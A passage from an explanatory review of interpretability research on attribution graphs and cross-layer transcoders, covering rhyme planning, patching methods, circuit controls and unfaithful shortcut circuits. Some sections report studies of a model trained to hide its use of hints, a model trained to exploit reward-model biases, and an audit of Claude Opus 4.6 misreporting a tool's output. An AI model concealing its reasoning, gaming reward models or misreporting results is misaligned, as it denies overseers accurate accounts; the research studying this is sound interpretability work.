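| Conversation with the assistant | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1.0 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 2.5 (active) | −0.5 (inactive) |

The −2.0 allows the model to answer the question about Jordan. A default graph leaves it out because inactive features have no nodes. The "can't answer" features were clearly active for Batkin, so the researchers could add them to the Jordan graph and trace what was suppressing them. The suppression came from features for known answers and familiar people, which the features for Michael Jordan had activated.

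Comparing prompts this way works only if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. The team has suggested a more general search, which would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features then become active.

The researchers tested the circuit by activating and suppressing its features. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

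Another example casts doubt on the label "known answer". When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and familiar-person features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. On this prompt, they seem to have responded to a familiar name, even though the model could not answer correctly.

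### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme at the last moment, when features for the right sound and the right subject would both favour "rabbit".

In the graph, much of the choice of rhyme came from the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line.

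The labels of these features don't indicate planning. For example, the "green" feature that the researchers used in their tests is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* likewise found that the features involved in planning a word appeared simply to represent that word. The evidence for planning comes from where the features are active and what they change later.

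Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating "green" changed the final word only when Lindsey and colleagues did so at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, so the planned word also seems to have affected the words leading up to it.

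They then activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This is better evidence of planning than a single couplet. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned.

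### Whether other models plan rhymes

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it and have tested open models instead. They distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation determines a later word, from backward planning, in which that representation also influences the words in between.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for SAE features that promoted a future word. Suppressing such a feature early also had to change the next word, change at least one word between that and the future word, and remove the future word. No feature met all these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, so the model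 seems to have improvised.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Features for "sort" were active before it wrote "digits", the name of the list it was about to sort. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model began a different program, which failed the tests.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced couplets in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning. Toward the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active.

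When the researchers replaced these sound features with those for another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Their normal rhyming rate was about 60%, so this is fairly good evidence of forward planning. The words in between changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to produce. The 14-billion-parameter model did plan backward on a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it chose "an" over "a" partly because a feature for "accountant" was already active.

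In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using sparse features. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and used the difference to steer the model. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though it worked less well in the models that were worst at rhyming. Steering at the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

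They also found evidence of backward planning in all the models. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the model supplied that rhyme about as often as it had supplied the original one for unsteered lines.

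The two studies may disagree about backward planning because they tested it differently. The Qwen-3 experiment kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could take the rhyme from that line whatever the second line said. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes small effects of the second line easier to detect.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the newline result using open CLTs on four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. With one of the Gemma 2 2B CLTs, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not redirect the rhyme.

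These features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin could not build attribution graphs with these CLTs and had to pick features by the words they promote. A second test avoided this problem by replacing the model's entire state at the newline. The replacement state came from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the preceding line, which set a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

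This fits Maar and colleagues' findings. Jacopin's replacement left the last word of the preceding line untouched, and the model could still attend to that word directly. Smaller models may keep the rhyme at that word, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and some larger Gemma models also use the newline. The Haiku result therefore does not transfer to other models in detail, even if some form of planning is common.

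Jacopin also found that a case study's result can depend heavily on which feature the researcher picks. In one small model, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the original probability. Even then, the probability of the injected word was below 1%.

### Models changed by further training

Developers often train a finished model further, and a CLT trained on the original may not fit the new version. In the 2026 workshop paper *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used this poor fit as evidence. They trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

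They then applied CLTs trained on the unmodified model to the modified one and looked for worse reconstruction as a sign of new computation. The changes were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. They also found two features, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every prompt they tested but had been inactive in the original model. They describe these features as possible parts of a circuit that hides the use of hints.

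This locates a change but does not explain it. The hint-specific part of the change was about ten times smaller than the total, and the CLTs could not separate the effect of reading a hint from that of harmless changes in answer format. The two features may have responded to the new format.

The same problem affects a stronger claim in the paper. Singhal and Kumar conclude that the model conceals correct and wrong hints in the same way from a correlation of 0.971 between the reconstruction changes in the two conditions. But a format change common to both conditions would also produce a high correlation.

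Researchers can also train new features on the difference between two versions of a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes graphs built from such features, with the original model's computation left in the background. One graph traced why a model trained to reason at length wrote "Wait", a word such models use when they go back over a step. The largest contributors were new features that promote words of this kind. The graph explains more than a map of reconstruction errors does because it connects particular features to the word.

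Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose hidden habit they already knew. Its developers had trained it to satisfy the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup.

Features for reward-model biases were active and looked like the obvious cause from their labels, but they contributed only weakly in the graph. Features for herbs and other recipe topics pushed the model more strongly towards "chocolate", so the model seems to have learned in training to associate chocolate with recipes in general. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", so even a weak path in the graph had been enough to decide the answer.

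### An audit of a released model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company used attribution graphs in its safety assessment of the model. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one case, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model wrote that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active on the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to mislead the user.

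The graph pointed to a more ordinary cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, attention to the tool's output favoured 492 through an "ends in 92" feature, but attention to the earlier calculation had a stronger influence and favoured 491 through an "ends in 91" feature.

The deception features became active only after the model had written "491", so they can't have caused that answer. But their labels may still have been accurate. Anthropic used a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and its description at the token after "491" mentioned a deceptive response. Anthropic concluded that the model being studied had inserted the number without intending to deceive, then recognised that its report was misleading.

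The timing of the deception features is strong evidence about those features. The rest of the explanation has weaker support, because it is based on one graph and the researchers report no intervention to test it. They could have suppressed the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reported 492.

The graph also can't rule out an intention to deceive that the features failed to capture. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods could easily miss computation that matters for safety. If an audit with these methods finds nothing wrong, they consider that only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

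## Evidence from perturbing the model: whether traced roles hold

Each path in an attribution graph implies what would happen if someone changed one of its features. If the "ends in 91" feature led Claude Opus 4.6 to report 491, suppressing it should make 492 more likely. If "Texas" leads to "Austin" by activating "say Austin" features, suppressing "Texas" should weaken those features as well as the answer. Researchers test these predictions by changing the features in the original model.

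*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that perturbations of the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. Perturbations of the original model may not agree with it. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and fail on unfamiliar text.

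### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure called constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. They choose a factor *M* by which to multiply the feature's activation, and a last layer for the intervention.
3. They run the model again with the recorded attention patterns. In each layer of the chosen range, they replace the MLP output with the recorded output plus the change in what the feature writes there.
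4. After the last layer of the range, they let the MLP layers respond normally, and measure how later features and the logits have changed.

With *y*_ℓ for the recorded MLP output at layer ℓ, *a* for the feature's activation and *d*_ℓ for the vector it writes at that layer, the new output is

*y*′_ℓ = *y*_ℓ + (*M* − 1) × *a* × *d*_ℓ

Setting *M* to 0 removes the feature. Setting it to −1 reverses the feature, which changes the output by twice as much.

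In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "Group". The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" became the most likely answer, at 85%. Most of the other likely answers also contained "DA", as we would expect if the paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" still worked.

Because the attention patterns stay fixed, this test, like the graph, can't show whether suppressing "Group" would also change where the model attends.

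### Double counting and the choice of layers

Adding or subtracting the feature's vectors at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but with cross-layer features this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and accounts for 1.0 unit of layer 3's output. In the original model, 0.6 of that might be layer 3's response to what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher removes the feature's contribution at layer 2, layer 3's output already falls by 0.6. Subtracting the full 1.0 as well would lower it by a total of 1.6. Constrained patching avoids this because it starts from the recorded output of layer 3 and subtracts 1.0 once.

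The drawback is that the model can't respond fully within the chosen range. If the range ends at layer 5, a feature in layer 3 may still react to the change, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are fixed, so at least part of the reaction's later effect is lost. Extending the range to every layer would fix all the MLP outputs and leave nothing to test, while a very short range would miss much of what a cross-layer feature writes.

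The graph can help with this choice. The "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the range should therefore increase the effect at first, but the effect should level off before layer 13 and shrink once the range covers the "say" features.

Another option, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so that they can respond to one another. This captures more knock-on effects, but errors accumulate as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the model's activity. According to Hanna and colleagues, the circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and also offers the constrained version. Two tests of the same feature can therefore give different results if they use different patching methods.

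Constrained patching also makes some predictions nearly certain to succeed. In the chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" to the answer, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" comes from the vectors that "Dallas" writes and "Texas" reads. The test changes those same vectors, so the effect on "Texas" comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. That effect is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where "Texas" reads its input. Changes in "say Austin" and the answer are therefore better evidence for the traced chain than a change in "Texas".

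### Why researchers reverse features

Setting a feature to zero to test its role often barely changes the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features have the roles shown in the graph. One likely reason is that intervening over a limited range of layers leaves out some of a feature's output. They therefore often set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and describe their choice of strength as "somewhat ad-hoc".

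The perturbation strength needed to produce a clear effect also depends on the group. In the acronym graph, one group that promotes the letter D has six features, while a group that promotes A has only one. Reversing the single A feature at its normal strength had only a minor effect on "DAG", but reversing it at five times that strength had a larger one.

Hanna and colleagues used still larger changes when they reproduced the Dallas result on Gemma-2-2B. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original activations. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to about 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

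As with other strong steering, this is better evidence that the features can control the answer than that the original answer depended on them.

### How accurate the predictions are

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs' predictions more broadly on 20 prompts. They first removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. Indirect paths therefore help predict a feature's effect, and a strongly active feature isn't necessarily important.

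The researchers then tested pairs of features by removing the earlier one and measuring the change in the later one, as a share of its original activation. The graph's influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with these changes. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two lists rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Few pairs had a large influence score but no effect, or the reverse.

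A correlation of 0.72 means the graph is a fairly good guide to which links are strong, but not that it predicts the size of an effect. The test also didn't account for whether an effect was positive or negative, because influence scores have no sign. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, where the test nearly guarantees agreement.

A third test compared the local replacement model with the original after the same perturbation. The team calculated how the perturbation had changed each model's internal state, then compared the two changes. With *u* for the change in the replacement model and *v* for the change in the original, the two measures are

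cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

normalised error = ‖*u* − *v*‖² / ‖*v*‖²

Cosine similarity measures whether the changes point in the same direction, while the error also reflects their size. One layer after the perturbation, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two equally large changes with a similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model's response is typically about the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the original's.

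Agreement worsens over further layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the old scale. The largest CLTs were also slightly less accurate on direction, even though they reconstruct the model's ordinary activity better. Perturbation tests are therefore still necessary when reconstruction error is low. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy, but their errors grew somewhat faster over several layers.

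In a narrower test, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" between edge weights and the effects of interventions. The researchers ran 36,000 interventions in 300 held-out conversations, adding a small push in a source feature's direction and measuring the change in the target's input. But they tested only the 40 strongest edges in each graph, so the result doesn't show whether the graphs miss important links.

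These results support claims such as "on this prompt, 'Texas' helps activate features that promote 'Austin' a few layers later", but not more precise ones, such as that "Texas" supplies 42% of the influence on the answer in the original model. A long chain needs its own test because errors build up along it.

The interventions in the case studies test the graph only weakly. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb whole groups of features and check only the general direction of the effect. They also try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This helps them find the layers where a feature matters, but it makes the effect look larger than it would at a range chosen in advance. The graph implies much finer predictions about any feature at any layer, and these remain mostly untested.

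### Necessary, sufficient and contributing features

A feature is necessary for an answer if removing the feature changes the answer. It is sufficient if keeping it and removing the alternatives leaves the answer unchanged. A feature can also contribute to an answer without being either.

An invented example shows all three. Suppose the model answers "Austin" whenever the total support for it is at least 1.0, and the "Texas" route is one of two or three sources of that support.

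| Support from "Texas" and other routes | Without "Texas" | With "Texas" alone | "Texas" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 + 1.1 | 1.1 (Austin) | 1.2 (Austin) | Sufficient, not necessary |
| 0.7 + 0.6 | 0.6 (another answer) | 0.7 (another answer) | Necessary, not sufficient |
| 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 | 1.1 (Austin) | 0.7 (another answer) | Neither, but it contributes |

In the first and third rows, removing "Texas" leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the support for it, so researchers also measure logits or probabilities. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a test of whether a mechanism matters, because they often find several mechanisms working in parallel.

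Sufficiency is hard to show for the simplified diagrams in case studies. Ameisen and colleagues don't test for it because their diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a low faithfulness score, so they were also far from sufficient.

### Controls for a claim about a role

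Removing almost any part of a model can damage its answers. To show that particular features have a role, a researcher should therefore compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing an equal number of random features. The random features must be active on the task, since removing an inactive feature does nothing. If the researcher tried several layer ranges and kept the best one, they should do the same for the random features.

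The way researchers intervene can also distort the result. With SAEs, they often replace the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction before changing a feature, and errors in the reconstruction can alter the answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) controls for this by comparing each edited run with one that uses the reconstruction but leaves every feature unchanged. Constrained patching largely avoids the problem because it adds a change to the recorded MLP output.

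A second check is whether outputs that the features should not affect stay the same. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the Spanish text "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", meaning "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". The model normally continued in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the "Spanish" features to −2 times their original values, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed while the sport stayed the same, which supports the features' role in choosing the language. This was a single example, and a stronger test would measure the effect on many unrelated tasks.

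Finally, a claim about more than one prompt needs to be tested on new prompts. If researchers select features because they matter on certain examples, testing them on those same examples will tend to confirm that they matter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests supernodes by swapping one entity for another, and includes matched controls.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

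In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied several of these controls to circuits for whole tasks. They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same units matter across examples of a task) and specific (removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would).

They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They built circuits from two kinds of unit, large components (whole MLP layers and attention heads) and individual MLP neurons.

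For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the units and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They measured consistency as "reuse", the average share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit.

They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed an equal number of random units of the same types from outside the circuit. Their measure of necessity is

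necessity = (accuracy without control units − accuracy without circuit) / normal accuracy

For example, if a model is normally 100% accurate, 90% accurate without the control units and 40% accurate without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Specificity is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits. If both drops are 60 points, specificity is zero, so the circuit matters for the task but isn't specific to it.

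The units were scored with two gradient-based methods. EAP-IG averages gradients at points between a normal prompt and an altered one, while RelP modifies the backward pass to treat attention patterns as fixed.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
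| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. An MLP layer has many functions, so it isn't surprising that removing the layer harms unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

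These conclusions held when the researchers removed units by replacing their activations with averages instead of zeros. The choice of scoring method mattered more than the choice of replacement value. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as the task.

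### The same test on SAE features

In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features on Gemma-2-2B, using EAP-IG. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors fixed, so the model gave its normal answers until they removed a feature. They drew control features only from those that had a score on at least one example.

The feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were smaller, however, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

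A circuit made of features shared across examples can miss the features that select the answer. In the name task, a model reads a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and has to answer "Frodo". Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

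The Boolean logic test has a different problem. The circuit had almost no measured necessity, but Gemma-2-2B was right only 51% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and removing a circuit can't reveal much about an ability the model lacks.

This experiment covered one model and did not use CLTs or attribution graphs, so its figures may not apply to the circuits that Ameisen and colleagues trace. Each per-example circuit could also be right despite low reuse, because the model may take the same step with different features on different prompts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do when it predicts "during". When Li and Subramani tried SAEs four times as wide on three tasks, reuse fell slightly on addition and stayed the same on the other two, though wider SAEs might be expected to lower reuse by splitting features more finely. They did not group similar features, so a role such as "select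 the name" could still be consistent for a supernode even though no single feature has it on every prompt.

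## Evidence from known mechanisms and rival units: whether the graph shows the model's own steps

A graph can pass perturbation tests and still show steps that the model doesn't take, because different mechanisms may respond in the same way to the few changes that researchers try. A stricter check is to trace a mechanism that researchers built themselves or that others have already worked out. Researchers can also trace the same behaviour with several kinds of unit and see which conclusions stay the same.

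### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two ReLU units do this exactly for each number:

|*x*_i| = ReLU(*x*_i) + ReLU(−*x*_i)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it recovered these units almost perfectly. Olah then added one fixed list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activates on *p* and outputs *p*:

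*p* × ReLU(λ *p* · *x* − *b*)

where λ and *b* are numbers set in training. The original network treats *p* like any other list. But the extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty, because it reproduces *p* with one active feature and the correct solution needs three.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1, *b* is 2, and no other feature is active. On *p*, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's output is correct. If we lower the first number in the list to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), but the feature's activation falls to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). An attribution graph for *p* would have no reconstruction error and perfect scores for completeness and replacement, yet it would wrongly show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs.

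Real language models do memorise some text, so a feature like this can also be correct. But the graph looks the same whether the model has memorised the passage or only the transcoder has.

Olah tested a possible remedy based on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the two Jacobians differ even though the outputs on *p* are identical. Olah therefore added a term to the training loss:

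‖*J*_MLP − *J*_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation, so the method compares their effects along random directions. The method removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Training can also lower the new term without fixing the mechanism, by creating features that have large weights but are barely active. In a real model, researchers may not want a perfect match, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that the features shouldn't copy. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

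Transcoders seem to recover known features better than SAEs do. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model with known features, the transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the model one layer at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can depart from the original's. A CLT's mechanism can depart further because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one.

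*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can go wrong. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

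If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

This is 1 only when both XORs are true. The network therefore has to compute the XORs before it can compute the answer.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. No second-layer feature was active on any input. Four of the eight features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the results of both layers at once. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

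A graph built from this CLT would link the inputs directly to the answer, with no link from the XOR results. It would imply that changing those results after the first layer has no effect on the answer, although the answer depends on them in the original network. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data found the correct second step.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The penalty roughly counts active features, so adding a separate second-layer feature would increase it, while a first-layer feature that is already active can write to the second layer with little increase.

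The penalty measures the size of a feature's decoder vectors by joining them into one long vector and taking its length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write one such vector to a single layer have a total length of 4. The tanh function in the penalty changes the exact amounts, but using one feature across several layers still gives a smaller penalty.

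The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders the numbers were similar across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the most likely output came from features in the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

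This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that the CLT is wrong, since a CLT is supposed to replace repeated features with a single early one. The MIT software licence provides a more specific case. Gemma-2-2B continues the licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features and made the answer look like pure memorisation.

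The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers reversed these features at 0.7 times their normal strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model can't have memorised. This is good evidence that the verb features can control the form of the word, and that the CLT graph omitted something relevant. We don't know how much the original prediction depended on these features, and the researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the model doesn't take.

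### Objections and proposed remedies

Critics of the toy model pointed out that one layer is enough to compute its function, and asked whether the missing step matters if the CLT always gives the right output. One suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, since an unfaithful circuit is mainly a problem when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as two methods of multiplication do.

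People use circuit tracing to learn whether a model reasoned through a step or retrieved a memorised answer, and here the CLT gets this wrong. The practical objection has some force for researchers who only want to predict outputs, since they may not need the intermediate steps. The toy model's small size is a better reason for caution. It has only 16 inputs, and a lookup table for ordinary language would need far more features, so a CLT may be less likely to learn this shortcut when trained on a real model.

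The researchers propose penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers would be 4 instead of 2. They had not tested this, and someone who tried a version of it on CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but shortcuts within those layers would remain possible.

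Researchers can check a suspicious graph by blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should persist if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and disappear if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

Goodfire tested a CLT on a mechanism that researchers had already partly worked out in a real model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to predict a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

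Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible final year.

The CLT had features that promote later years, but they often behaved differently from the neurons. The feature that contributed most to "18" promoted high numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Other features were very narrow, with one contributing only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature even promoted low years more than high ones.

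Some features resembled nothing in the earlier account. For example, one promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong".

The comparison is inexact because the 2023 study selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using only one, which would tend to pick out features specific to 11. Goodfire also examined each feature's direct effect separately, but several narrow features could together produce a general "greater than" rule. The result supports the CLT as a way to find relevant features, but it doesn't show that the model itself divides the task into these special cases.

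The same doubt applies to the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that such lookup features miss important structure, because other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. They tried replacing transcoder features with units that each apply a whole linear transformation when active. In the 18-layer research model, the new units matched the original layer's Jacobian better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller ones. But the new units are harder to read in a graph, and some seem redundant, such as a "France" transformation that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

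### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

Ameisen and colleagues preferred CLTs to per-layer transcoders partly because CLT graphs had shorter paths and relied less on error nodes. The table gives the average path lengths from prompt to output and the scores for the "telephone" example.

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
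| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are close, but the per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score, probably because errors build up along its longer paths. Longer paths are also easier to break, because a researcher may be unable to trace a path back past a layer whose transcoder lacks the relevant feature.

But the shorter graph may leave out part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a chain of repeated Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph showed none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

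The replacement score can't show which graph is right. The CLT for the XOR network would score a perfect 1 because it makes no errors, but its graph would still be wrong. The shorter paths are an advantage only if the steps they remove just repeated other steps.

### Circuits made of neurons

A third option is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. This avoids the risk that a trained replacement has learned a different mechanism, and needs no error nodes. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons because circuits made from them seemed far too large.

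Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of that problem to how earlier studies made the comparison. An MLP layer first computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier studies had treated each number in the output as a "neuron". Each of these numbers combines the activations of many neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to have a separate function. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

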